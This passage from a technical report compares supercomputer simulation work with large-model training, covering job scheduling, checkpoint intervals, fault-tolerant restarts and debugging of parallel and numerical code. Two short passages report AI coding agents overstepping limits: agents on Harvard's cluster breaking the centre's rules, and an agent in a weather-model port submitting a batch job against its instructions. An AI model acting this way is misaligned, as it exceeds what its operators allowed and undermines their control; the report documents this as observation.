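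This limits what data filtering could achieve for communication code. A restricted science system that had never seen NCCL or MSCCL++ would make the same kind of errors as the models in *CommBench*, but a user could give it the manual. It is uncertain how well the system would do with the manual. CUCo relied on general models that had learned about neural networks, and its developers tested it without the staged search but not without the documentation.

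## Scheduling, launching and restarting jobs

The oceanographer's run on 500 GPUs shares a supercomputer with other people's jobs, so it starts only when the job scheduler can allocate the GPUs. She has to specify the resources her job needs, and the centre's administrators set the rules for who runs when. Training neural networks on a cluster involves both of these tasks. A long run in either field also has to recover from hardware failures, usually by saving a checkpoint (a copy of its state) at intervals and restarting from the latest one.

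### The job script

For the scheduler Slurm, her script might look like this:

```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --nodes=125
#SBATCH --gres=gpu:4
#SBATCH --ntasks-per-node=4
#SBATCH --time=12:00:00
srun ./ocean_model
```

It requests 125 nodes with four GPUs each for up to twelve hours. The `srun` command then starts one process per GPU on every node.

*Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) includes a script that launches Megatron-LM on the German supercomputer JUWELS Booster. The script has the same kind of header as the ocean script, requesting two nodes with four GPUs each for up to 20 minutes. It starts only one task per node, because a launcher on each node then starts the GPU processes. Megatron-LM's own options, such as the degree of tensor and pipeline parallelism, replace an ocean model's settings file. One line works around a change in Slurm 22.05, after which `srun` no longer picked up the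 number of processor cores requested in the header. A climate scientist who requested cores this way would have needed the same workaround. A system that can write the ocean script can therefore write most of the Megatron-LM script, and could look up the remaining options in the manual.

### Rules for the whole machine

The administrators' main tool is priority. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job's place in the queue at Harvard depends on factors such as how long it has waited, its class of service and its research group's fair share of the machine. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes similar rules on two clusters at Meta, where each project also has a GPU limit.

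Strict priority would leave many nodes idle. Suppose a machine has 200 nodes and a running job will occupy 100 of them for three more hours. The oceanographer's job is next but needs 125 nodes, so the other 100 would sit idle until the running job finished. With backfill, the scheduler reserves nodes for her job in three hours and lets smaller jobs use the idle ones until then. A 90-node job with a two-hour limit can start at once. If its owner had requested four hours to be safe, it would have to wait, because it would leave only 110 nodes free when her job was due to start. Users who request much more time than they need therefore make the machine harder to fill, but if they request too little, the scheduler kills their job when the limit expires.

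The scheduler also has to start all the ranks of a job together, which Kokolis and colleagues call gang scheduling. An all-reduce needs every rank, so a program written for 500 GPUs cannot run on 499. For the same reason, one failed node usually stops the whole job. Slurm places the ranks close together on the network when it can, so that their messages pass through fewer switches, which helps both halo exchanges and gradient sums.

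Preemption means stopping a running job to make room for a more important one. On Meta's clusters, a job can be preempted once it has run for two hours. This rule gets large jobs started quickly, but large jobs that fail can interrupt many others when they restart. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 preemptions of other jobs. On the larger cluster, such preemptions accounted for 16% of the computing time lost to hardware failures.

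Meta's administrators therefore put much of their effort into keeping jobs off bad nodes. Health checks run on every node every five minutes, and the scheduler stops using a node that fails one. Some nodes pass the checks but keep causing failures, so Kokolis and colleagues also searched the records for them. They found 40, and the failure rate of jobs on at least 512 GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. This work requires knowledge of hardware and queues, but not of what the jobs compute.

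### Job mix and the use of Slurm

Harvard's cluster has about 2,000 GPUs and 122,000 processor cores. In just under four weeks of July 2026, 1,611 users submitted 7.1 million jobs, or roughly 270,000 a day, counting each task in a batch of similar jobs separately. The average job used about five core-hours. The oceanographer's run would take a quarter of the GPUs. A job that large would be very unusual at Harvard, but a national supercomputing centre would normally run more of them.

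Administrators of AI clusters, like those of scientific-computing clusters, have to fit a few large jobs among many small ones. Meta's larger research cluster has 16,000 GPUs and receives about 7,200 jobs a day. More than 40% of these jobs use a single GPU, often for development or testing a model, but jobs on 256 or more GPUs take 66% of the GPU time. Hardware failures affect 0.2% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 18.7% of the cluster's running time.

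A cluster reserved for one large language model has hardly any queue to manage, and most of the work is instead recovering from failures. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024, for example, held 16,384 GPUs for 54 days.

Slurm is common in both scientific computing and AI. It runs Harvard's cluster, JUWELS Booster and Meta's two research clusters, whose designers chose standard HPC software. NVIDIA bought SchedMD, which develops Slurm, on 15 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities*, 2025). NVIDIA says that more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use Slurm, and that developers of large AI models use it to train and run them. It promised to keep Slurm open-source and usable on other makers' hardware.

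The purchase shows that a leading supplier to both fields regards Slurm as important to both, but NVIDIA gave no figure for training clusters, and some of the largest don't use it. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs its training jobs with its own scheduler on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. *MoFa* (2025) also assumes Kubernetes in describing how training jobs recover: the system restarts only the crashed processes if the software failed, replaces a node if the hardware failed, and reallocates every node if the cause is unknown. Someone who knew only Slurm would have to learn new commands to use Kubernetes, but the reasons for starting ranks together and placing them close to each other would be the same.

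### How often to save a checkpoint

In 1974, J. W. Young worked out how often a job should save its progress to minimize the total time spent writing files and repeating lost work. John Daly later refined the result.

Suppose that saving stops the calculation for *s* minutes, that the program saves every τ minutes, and that failures occur on average *M* minutes apart. Saving then takes up a share *s*/τ of the time. After a failure, the program goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats everything since. On average this is half an interval, τ/2, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average holds however the failures are distributed in time. Repeated work thus takes up a share τ/(2*M*), and in total

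lost share = s/τ + τ/(2M)

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to τ to zero:

−s/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, so τ = √(2 × s × M)

At this interval, called the Young–Daly interval, the program spends equal time saving and repeating work, and the share of time lost is √(2*s*/*M*).

The Llama 3 run shows what this meant for training in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 78% of them due to hardware. That is one every 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If each save stopped training for one minute, the best interval would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving would cost 5.2% of the time and repeated work another 5.2%, for a total of about 10%. (ByteDance's engineers cite 2.78 hours between failures for the same run. This corresponds to 466 interruptions, so it probably includes planned ones.)

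Meta reported more than 90% effective training time even though restarts also took time, so its saves probably stopped training for less than a minute each. If each save stops training for ten seconds, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes, and 4.2% of training time is lost. Each restart could then take nearly 11 minutes before effective training time fell below 90%.

For the oceanographer's run, assume again that a save takes one minute, and that her 125 nodes fail as often as those in Meta's research clusters. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per thousand node-days on one cluster and 2.34 on the other. Her nodes have four GPUs each, half as many as Meta's, so even the lower rate may overestimate how often they fail.

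| One-minute save | Llama 3 | Climate run, 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days | Climate run, 2.34 failures per 1,000 node-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16,384 | 500 | 500 |
| Mean time between failures | 3.1 hours | 29.5 hours | 82 hours |
| Time between checkpoints | 19 minutes | 60 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Time lost | 10.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

If her model took five minutes to save, the loss at the higher failure rate would rise to 7.5%. She needs checkpoints even without failures, because a simulation of many years won't finish within one job's time limit. The new GPU version of FESOM2 lacks restart files and would need them first.

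The formula leaves out the time to restart. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, include it and get a slightly longer interval. With a failure every hour, 30-second saves and 16 minutes to recover, the interval is 9.2 minutes instead of 7.7. They also advise keeping more than one checkpoint, because the latest one may contain an error that went unnoticed when it was saved.

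Young's formula is also only an approximation. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) uses it for simulations and warns that it holds only when failures are far apart compared with the time a save takes. At a fixed failure rate per node, the share of time lost grows with the square root of the number of nodes, so a job on four times as many nodes loses twice the share. This is now a serious problem for the largest training runs.

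### Restarting very large training runs

A recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs achieved 95% to 97% effective time. But Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that at 100,000 GPUs a failure occurs every 18 minutes and an ordinary restart takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%, before counting saves and repeated work.

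Part of the restart time goes to finding replacement machines. If the whole job goes back to Meta's internal cloud for new GPUs, this can take five minutes. Keeping a few spare machines ready removes most of that delay. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how ByteDance decides how many to keep. The company estimates each machine's daily chance of failing, treats failures as independent, and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. For 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, four spares were enough. In simulated failures, this made recovery up to about 11 times faster than putting the whole job back in the queue.

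Over three months and 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance, engineers stopped runs 9,582 times to change code or data, which made up 17% of all incidents. ByteDance's system swaps the code while keeping the machines, which took 65 seconds on 1,024 machines, compared with 768 seconds for requeueing. It holds less urgent changes until the next failure, since one is bound to come soon. Climate scientists, by contrast, usually keep the code fixed during a production run so that its results stay comparable.

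ByteDance also avoids reading checkpoints back from remote storage. Each rank copies its state into its own machine's main memory and sends a second copy to another machine when training leaves the network idle. If a machine fails, its replacement can fetch that second copy. On 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for Megatron-LM's ordinary method. At Llama 3's failure rate, a 0.02-second save gives a Young–Daly interval of about 21 seconds, roughly the length of one training step in Meta's largest runs, and ByteDance does save after every step. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs reached 97% effective time.

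Scientific computing has versions of both methods. A scientist can request a few more nodes than her program needs and restart on the ones that still work. HPC researchers have long studied keeping checkpoints in other nodes' memory, which they call diskless checkpointing. But the details of ByteDance's version are specific to training. Its system sometimes removes a whole pipeline group of machines when it can't tell which one is faulty, so each rank has to keep the second copy of its checkpoint outside its own pipeline, tensor and data groups.

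Meta's solution depends more on how training works. As Si and colleagues also described, its all-reduce can leave out a failed group of GPUs while the other groups carry on. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the failed group rejoins by copying the weights and other training state directly from the healthy groups' GPUs while those groups work on a training step. At the end of the step, the returning group contributes a gradient of zero, receives the same sum as the other groups, and makes the same update, so it ends up with the same weights. This method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective time from 44% to 80%. In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, it had no significant effect on the quality of the final model.

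An ocean model can't recover this way, because normally no other rank holds a current copy of the missing cells. Training a system only on simulation codes would cover checkpoints and spare nodes, but probably not the zero-gradient method.

These methods are hard to compare because each company tested its own method on its own machines. *FailBench* (2026) reports that no published study had compared them on the same cluster with the same failures. Its own comparison used only eight GPUs, so it can show which designs stop after a failure but not how much overhead they would add at full scale.

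### AI systems as users and as schedulers

AI agents already submit many of the jobs on scientific clusters. In Harvard's logs, people who ran coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex made up 19.5% of users but accounted for 55.8% of jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. Zheng and colleagues identified agents by tracing which program started each command.

The agents were good at correcting a failed request. After a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. They took a median of 16 minutes to inspect a job, edit it and submit the next one, while people took 30. They also cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, often because they were using short jobs as trials. But agents lost what they had learned when a session ended. Among agent users who had failures, 57% had the same failure on at least two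 separate occasions. Some agents also broke the centre's rules, for example by running calculations on the shared login machines or production jobs in the queue reserved for tests.

The two groups consisted of different people doing different work, so these figures don't measure how much an agent helps. The figures also don't show how many scripts were right the first time. Unlike Argonne's support assistant, Harvard's agents could submit a job and see the result.

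Scheduling jobs for a whole machine is a harder test. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling* (Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as schedulers for a simulated 256-node cluster. Before each decision, the model received the free nodes and memory, the waiting jobs and its earlier choices. It could start a job, backfill a smaller one, or wait. The simulator rejected impossible choices and returned the reason. The tests covered seven kinds of workload, each with 10 to 100 jobs.

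When a few very long jobs threatened to hold up many short ones, the models kept waiting times much shorter than a first-come-first-served rule did. With large parallel jobs, the models and OR-Tools, Google's conventional optimisation software, both finished over 1.2 times as many jobs per hour as first-come-first-served. But that rule took jobs strictly in order of arrival, while the models could backfill. Real centres already backfill, so the comparison exaggerates what they would gain. Jadhav and colleagues also found the models too slow and costly for live use, and they didn't test placement on the network or preemption. A queue of 100 jobs is also tiny compared with Harvard's.

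*Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025) tested 21 models on a scheduling problem given in a single prompt, and recommends using such models alongside people and conventional solvers. Stronger models than these older ones might schedule better, but calling a large model for every decision would still be slow on a busy machine.

A language model can avoid that delay by writing the scheduling program instead of making each decision. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs by repeatedly varying and testing them, has produced a cluster-scheduling policy. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists this policy as having run both in simulation and in production, and describes the HPC studies as smaller in scale. Such a policy uses the same inputs (job sizes, time limits and free machines) whether the jobs simulate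 oceans or train neural networks. A restricted science system that could write one for a climate centre could probably also write one for a training cluster, if it had that cluster's job records for testing.

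## Finding faults in parallel and numerical code

A parallel program can hang, crash, run slowly or give a wrong answer. Engineers search for the cause in roughly the same order whether the program simulates an ocean or trains a neural network. The oceanographer's last request called for such a search, because her run on 500 GPUs had stopped producing output after forty minutes.

| Symptom | Usual order of diagnosis |
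|---|---|
| Hang | Check that the ranks are stuck and not just slow; find the line each rank has reached; pick out the ranks that differ; find out why they took another path |
| Crash | Find the rank that failed first; read its first error; rule out full memory and a bad node; rerun the smallest case that still fails |
| Slow run | Compare the speed with an earlier run or an estimate; check whether one rank or all of them are slow; profile; change one thing at a time |
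| Wrong answer | Repeat the run to see whether the result is stable; compare it with a trusted version on the same input; find the first step where the two differ by more than rounding; test that step alone |

### Hangs, crashes and slow runs

For the oceanographer's hang, an engineer would attach a debugger and print each rank's call stack, the list of functions it is currently running. Suppose 499 ranks are waiting in the pressure solver's all-reduce and rank 212 is waiting for a halo message. Rank 212 must have left the solver before the others. The engineer would then check the test that ends the solver's loop, and might find that each rank compares its own error with the limit. Using the error summed over all ranks would fix the hang, because every rank would leave the loop together.

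In a training run, 499 ranks might be waiting in the gradient sum while one has moved on to save a checkpoint. An engineer can use the same reasoning to trace this to the loop over training examples, where that rank had one batch fewer than the others. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar case from the training framework DeepSpeed, in which GPU processes had unequal numbers of batches and training stalled. Finding the mismatched rank can take more work with NCCL, because its calls return before the sum is finished. The call stack may then show a line after the call, and the engineer needs a log of the collectives each rank has started.

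Scientific computing has long had tools for this search. *Debugging Tool for Localizing Faulty Processes in Message Passing Programs* describes MPI-PD, which records each process's MPI calls and identifies the processes that caused a failure. In a test on 28 faulty programs by graduate students, it succeeded for 12. It could not help when every process had stopped outside the MPI calls. The programmer then has to search the code between the last successful MPI call and the next expected one. The same method works for a training run, with NCCL calls in place of MPI calls.

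A crash on one rank usually makes the others fail too, and their error messages can make the first one hard to find. The engineer sorts the messages by time to find the rank that failed first. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu et al., 2025) describes a fault in Colossal-AI, another training framework, that made this impossible. A failed worker node didn't report the failure to the main node, so the launcher kept listing it as running normally.

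Another Colossal-AI fault caused crashes or wrong results. After a process sent its gradients, it cleared the whole buffer, including gradients that other operations still needed. The fix was to clear only the gradients already sent. A halo exchange has the same fault if a rank overwrites the edge values in its send buffer before it has finished sending them.

When a run is slow, the engineer first checks whether one rank is delaying the others. All ranks wait for the slowest one at each collective, so the slow rank spends the least time waiting. If all ranks are equally slow, the next step is to profile the code. In FESOM2, a profile showed that copying took most of the time. One slowdown in Colossal-AI came from a single setting, the size of the "bucket" in which the framework collects gradients before sending them. It had been set to 12 terabytes. Presumably the bucket never filled, so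 the framework could not send some gradients while it was still computing others. The developers changed the size to 12 megabytes.

### Why the order of a sum matters

An engineer who looks into a wrong answer has to allow for rounding, as in the FESOM2 port, and in 32-bit numbers its effect can be large. A 32-bit number keeps 24 binary digits, so near 10⁸ it can represent only every eighth whole number. Adding 1 to 10⁸ therefore gives 10⁸ again, and

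(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) explains that in a parallel program the order can change between runs, because it depends on how the system schedules and balances the work. On a GPU, for example, each thread may add its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the threads don't always finish in the same order.

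*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling a million random double-precision numbers changed their sum by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in one trial and 4 × 10⁻¹³ in another. Some tests of the quantum-mechanics program CP2K allow a difference of only 10⁻¹⁴, so a correct program could fail them, but a looser limit lets real errors through. The paper also cites an earlier study of a solver like the one for ocean pressure, in which the accumulated error could exceed 20% after six or seven rounds on one type of supercomputer.

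A programmer can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions. In one method, groups of threads add their numbers in a tree, and the last group to finish combines the partial sums in a set order. Shanmugavelu's group ran an ordinary parallel sum on a CPU ten times and got five different results. A version that forced the additions into order gave the same result every time, but this reduces how much the processor can do in parallel.

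The variation didn't always follow a bell curve, so an engineer can't safely assume one when setting a tolerance. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that parallel sums were among the largest sources of variation in PyTorch functions, and they warn that training can be extremely sensitive to such small differences. They give the same explanation and remedies for simulations and neural networks.

Rounding can also cause a hang. *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit, Jan 25--26, 2017, Washington, DC* (2017) describes an MPI program that ran partly on ordinary Intel processors and partly on Intel's Xeon Phi. Each side calculated the number of messages by dividing the same two values, but one got 63 and the other got 62 because their compiler settings differed. The program sent 63 messages but tried to receive only 62, so it hung. The developers needed days to find the cause.

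### A wrong answer in a weather model

A GPU port of the storm model CReSS shows how to search for wrong answers systematically. Hoshino, Kato and colleagues describe it in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code*, published in August 2026. CReSS has about 260,000 lines of Fortran, and scientists have improved it since 1998 by comparing its output with observations. The group wanted to keep it reliable, so they used Claude Code, with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, to add OpenACC directives and build the tests.

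The code has 387 parallel regions. Their test case, a typhoon over the western Pacific in September 2022, uses 162 of them, and each became a GPU kernel. The grid has about 100 million points, and the test covers 30 simulated minutes in 360 time steps. Each kernel went through these stages:

1. The original model runs on the CPU and saves the kernel's inputs and outputs at the last time step that uses it. By then the storm has developed, so the values are more realistic than invented ones.
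2. The agent puts the kernel into a small program of its own and runs it on the CPU with the saved inputs. If the outputs don't match the saved ones, the agent extracted the kernel wrongly.
3. The agent makes a GPU version and compares its outputs with the same saved values.
4. The kernel goes back into the full model, with a switch to choose between the CPU and GPU versions.

For every element, the test computes

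error = |new value − saved value| / max(|saved value|, 10⁻²⁰)

and the kernel passes if no error exceeds 10⁻⁵. CReSS uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so this leaves some room for rounding to build up. Five kernels exceeded the limit, each at a single element, and remained over it after the group had looked for mistakes.

| Kernel | What differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| bruntv | A heat correction applied only on the GPU | The CPU calculated a temperature of 233.16002 K and the GPU 233.16000 K, and the correction applies at or below 233.16 K |
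| disptke | A result that depends on exponentials, logarithms and square roots | The GPU's versions of these functions give slightly different values, and a subtraction of nearly equal numbers magnified the difference |
| cloudcov | A very large relative error | The saved value was exactly zero, and the real difference was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| siadjst | An adjustment in the cloud physics | A tiny difference put a value on the other side of a threshold |
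| swadjst | Another adjustment in the cloud physics | The same kind of threshold |

In bruntv, the two temperatures were neighbouring 32-bit numbers, the closest they could be without being equal. In cloudcov, the formula divides by 10⁻²⁰ and gives an error of nearly two trillion. The model's developers accepted all five differences for this typhoon. Someone who knew only about GPUs could have traced the causes, but deciding that the differences didn't matter required knowledge of storms.

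The full model then passed a test that required it to reproduce the highest and lowest pressure disturbances to within one part in 10,000. A time step took 1.88 seconds on the GPU and 9.51 seconds on a 72-core CPU, so the port was 5.1 times faster. Hoshino and colleagues left out more aggressive optimisations, such as fusing kernels, because those would have needed other tests.

The full model gave wrong results even though the kernels had passed their tests. The agent had left out a branch in one kernel that the model used in the middle of the run but not at the saved step. The group found the kernels responsible by switching sets of GPU kernels on and off. Saving every step would catch such errors, but a single step already took up more than 400 GB in a minimal setup. The port is therefore tested for this typhoon but not for every path through the 162 kernels.

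### AI agents as fault-finders

In the CReSS project, the agent wrote tests well but was less reliable at explaining why a test had failed. Building the tests took more than half of the development time. CReSS needed instructions to save data at more than 2,000 places, so even 99% accuracy would leave about 20 errors, and each new attempt to save the data took about an hour. The group found that a compiler setting could catch omissions before a run started. It reports every variable without an explicit declaration of how threads share it, so the agent could complete its list from the compiler's messages.

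Some errors were harder to find. When a physics option is off, CReSS saves memory by passing a tiny placeholder instead of a full array. Saving the placeholder as a full array causes a crash inside the saving routine. In one run, the agent wrongly blamed the saving routine and rewrote it repeatedly until a person stopped the run. The mistake was in the agent's list of which variables to save and when.

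Hoshino's group then tested remedies on 15 kernels, with five runs per setup. When the agent received the full instructions only in its first session and a progress report afterwards, it finished in three of the five runs. When the instructions stayed available as files, it finished in all five, but some runs repeated the computationally demanding simulation five or seven times. A rule to look for similar mistakes after each failure cut this to between one and three times in the four runs that finished. The group stopped the fifth because the agent had submitted a batch job against its instructions. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the agent was weakest at planning its search, since it tended to repair one symptom and immediately try again.

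An older model did much worse. In *Improving MPI Error Detection and Repair with Large Language Models*, Piersall, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 241 short MPI programs and asked whether each contained a bug. The bugs included mismatched messages, collectives in the wrong order and missing waits. The model was right 44% of the time. Nine worked examples of bugs raised its accuracy to 56%, and adding a step-by-step checklist raised it to 78%. But 174 of the programs were faulty, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 72%. With the examples and checklist, the model missed only about four of the faulty programs but also reported bugs in about 50 of the 67 correct ones. Examples of MPI bugs helped this old model, but the study gives little idea of what current systems can do.

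### A wrong answer in a training run

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built *TTrace*, a tool for Megatron-LM that works much like the CReSS tests. It checks for silent bugs, which change the result of training without causing a crash or an error message. Developers usually look for these bugs by comparing the loss with that of a correct run. In one example, the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%, whereas TTrace needs only one training step.

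The trusted version is a small copy of the network on a single GPU, where communication bugs can't occur. TTrace first runs this version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as a rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much rounding errors grow by the time they reach each part of the network, which gives a separate limit for each part. Ren and colleagues did something similar for NICAM, running the model many times with tiny changes to the starting temperatures.

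TTrace then runs the parallel version with the same weights and examples. Each GPU may hold only a piece of an array, so the tool joins the pieces, checks that none overlap or are missing, and compares the whole array with the trusted one. An early mistake makes everything after it wrong, so TTrace finds the source by giving every part of the network the same input in both versions. Only the faulty part then gives a different output. The assistant in the FESOM2 port built a tool that did the same for individual routines.

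One fault was in the first layer, which looks up a list of numbers in a table for each piece of text. When several GPUs shared the table, a wrong mask made them select the wrong entries. TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, including in runs with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. To use TTrace, a developer has to add fewer than ten lines of code and describe how the framework divides each array.

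The two methods differ most in how they measure error. CReSS's test checks every element, while TTrace calculates one relative error for a whole array. One element on the wrong side of a threshold, as in bruntv, would hardly change TTrace's result. Measuring error this way is probably reasonable for most layers of a network, which have few thresholds. A weather model has many, and one wrong decision about whether ice forms could affect the rest of the simulation. Someone who moved from CReSS to Megatron-LM would have to learn how frameworks compute gradients automatically, since that makes it hard to stop the program during the backward pass. They would already know how to save a trusted result, set a limit and isolate the faulty part.

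### Short number formats and loss scaling

The 16-bit numbers in training frameworks cause faults that are less common in simulations. The format FP16 can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁸ therefore becomes zero, and the weight it belongs to stops learning. Loss scaling prevents this. The framework multiplies the loss by a constant *S* before the backward pass, and by the chain rule every gradient becomes *S* times larger:

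gradient of (S × loss) = S × gradient of loss

With *S* = 1,024, the gradient becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can store to within 0.15%. The framework later converts it to 32 bits and divides by *S* to get the original value.

The constant can also be too large. The largest finite FP16 value is 65,504, so multiplying a gradient of 100 by 1,024 gives infinity. Many frameworks therefore adjust *S* during training. If a gradient is infinite or not a number, they skip that update and reduce *S*. They raise it again after many steps without a problem. When each rank holds only a share of the gradients, one rank may find an infinity that the others don't. The ranks have to combine their checks in a small all-reduce so that they either all skip the update or all make it.

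Weights stored in FP16 can also lose small updates. The next FP16 number above 1 is about 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, just as adding 1 to 10⁸ did in 32 bits. Frameworks therefore usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and apply the updates to it. Another 16-bit format, BF16, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers and usually needs no loss scaling, but it is even coarser than FP16, and its next number above 1 is about 1.008.

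Faults in this part of a framework can be hard to trace. Yu and colleagues describe DeepSpeed users who saw warnings about loss scaling although they had turned it off. The warnings were correct, because DeepSpeed had handled FP16 data as BF16 during communication, which produced infinite gradients. The person who reported the problem had suspected the warning code. Ma, Zhan and colleagues describe a Colossal-AI case in which PyTorch's scaling skipped some early updates when the program added up gradients over several batches before each update.

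A climate programmer would recognise numbers that are too small, too large or too coarsely rounded, and would know to look for the first infinity. They would not know that multiplying the loss by 1,024 leaves the gradient the same once it is scaled back down, or that training, unlike a simulation, can safely skip an occasional step when a number overflows.

### Two studies of faults in training frameworks

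Two studies examined reported faults in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. Ma, Zhan and colleagues (December 2025) looked at problems users had. They took 849 closed reports from the frameworks' public websites and left out those that had led to a change in the framework's own code. The last column of the table gives the share they labelled as unique to distributed frameworks.

| Stage | Share of the 849 issues | Labelled unique |
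|---|---|---|
| Building and importing the software | 24.7% | about 2% |
| Setting up communication | 9.3% | 94.9% |
| Preparing data and model | 6.0% | 39.2% |
| Training and evaluation | 49.8% | 58.2% |
| Inference (running a trained model) | 10.1% | 44.2% |

The 2% figure follows from the other rows and the overall share of 45.1%. Mismatched versions caused about 40% of the problems in the first stage, and mistakes in the launcher or its settings caused nearly half in the second stage. During training, the most common problem was unexpected performance, which covers both slow runs and unstable numbers, followed by memory problems. Choosing compatible software versions solved 37% of the issues with a known cause, and changing settings for communication and other distributed features solved 32%.

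In a June 2025 study, Yu and colleagues examined 308 faults inside the frameworks themselves, 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Megatron-LM. All of them led to code changes. The four most common root causes were misuse of a programming interface, wrong configuration, incorrect implementation and missing checks. For example, some code failed when there was only one GPU because a check was missing. Less common causes included incompatible software or hardware, wrong conditions, steps in the wrong order and poor error handling.

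Four more causes in the study come from the distributed design: errors in allocating data to devices, in communication between nodes, in handling arrays spread over several GPUs, and in operations that run at the same time. Crashes, wrong results and failed builds were the most common symptoms, and hangs were the rarest. Almost any root cause could produce the common symptoms, so it was hard to identify the cause from the symptom alone.

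Developers fixed 48% of the faults by changing ten lines or fewer. One repair in Megatron-LM swapped a function that requires an array stored in one continuous block of memory for one that doesn't. But 20% of the repairs took more than 50 lines, and one in Colossal-AI took nearly five months and 1,775 lines. Even a short repair can take a long time to find. One DeepSpeed fault appeared only with a large model on eight GPUs and a terabyte of main memory, and a user with a smaller machine couldn't reproduce it.

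### Which faults an HPC engineer would recognise

Ma's group labelled 45.1% of these problems as unique after comparing distributed frameworks with general-purpose ones used on a single device. They didn't compare them with HPC, so the figure doesn't show that almost half the problems are new to anyone from outside AI. The "unique" problems include wrong Slurm settings, wrong rank numbers, start-up hangs in MPI and firewalls that block messages between nodes, all of which a supercomputer engineer deals with. Setting up communication accounts for about a fifth of all the issues labelled unique.

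Yu and colleagues also argue that faults in these frameworks differ from those in traditional parallel programs. One reason they give is that GPUs have separate memories and must send each other data, while processors in shared-memory systems can read the same memory. But the ranks of an MPI program also have separate memories, so training does not differ from most large simulations in this respect.

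Neither study compares its categories with HPC, so the sorting below is this report's own judgement, based on what someone would need to know to diagnose each kind of fault. The percentages are shares of all 849 user issues.

| | Problems met by users | Root causes inside the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Build and import (24.7%); communication setup (9.3%); during training: general program errors (5.5%), communication errors (2.6%), sudden termination (2.5%), device setup (2.0%), hangs (1.7%), incompatible versions (1.0%) | Misused interfaces; wrong configuration; missing checks; wrong conditions; incompatible software or hardware; poor error handling; communication between nodes; simultaneous operations |
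| Partly familiar | Unexpected performance (11.0%); memory (9.8%); failed components (3.3%); mismatched arrays (3.0%); checkpoints (1.9%); data and model preparation (6.0%); inference (10.1%) | Allocation of data to devices; arrays spread over GPUs; steps in the wrong order; incorrect implementation |
| Specific to training | Errors in carrying out training, such as faulty loss scaling or several models under one optimizer (5.4%) | No whole category, but individual cases in most of them |

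About 49% of the user issues count as familiar, 45% as partly familiar and 5% as specific to training. Even if every partly familiar issue required knowledge of neural networks, about half of all the issues would not. But half of the familiar issues are installation problems, which provide little evidence about whether someone could build a training framework. Without them, about a third of the remaining issues are familiar.

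The middle group is large because its categories mix different kinds of fault. "Unexpected performance" includes unnecessary memory copies, which FESOM2's developers would have spotted, and sudden jumps in the learning rate, which they probably wouldn't. The framework faults are also mixed. In one allocation error, DeepSpeed created certain arrays on the CPU when the rest were on the GPU, a mistake that anyone who has ported a climate model would recognise. In an ordering error, the code changed the learning rate only after it had updated the weights. An HPC engineer could see that the order differed from the documentation, but would have to know how training works to see why it mattered.

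## Where scientific computing ends and large-model training begins

Some of the programs that scientists run on supercomputers train neural networks. Scientists who want help with these programs are asking directly for AI engineering, and their requests range from computing gradients in a physics code to training a network with billions of weights.

### Gradients through a land model

A climate model has parameters that nobody can measure well, such as how readily leaves release water vapour. To tune a parameter θ, a scientist needs to know how the model's error *J* changes with it. The simple method is to run the model twice with slightly different values:

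dJ/dθ ≈ [J(θ + h) − J(θ − h)] / 2h

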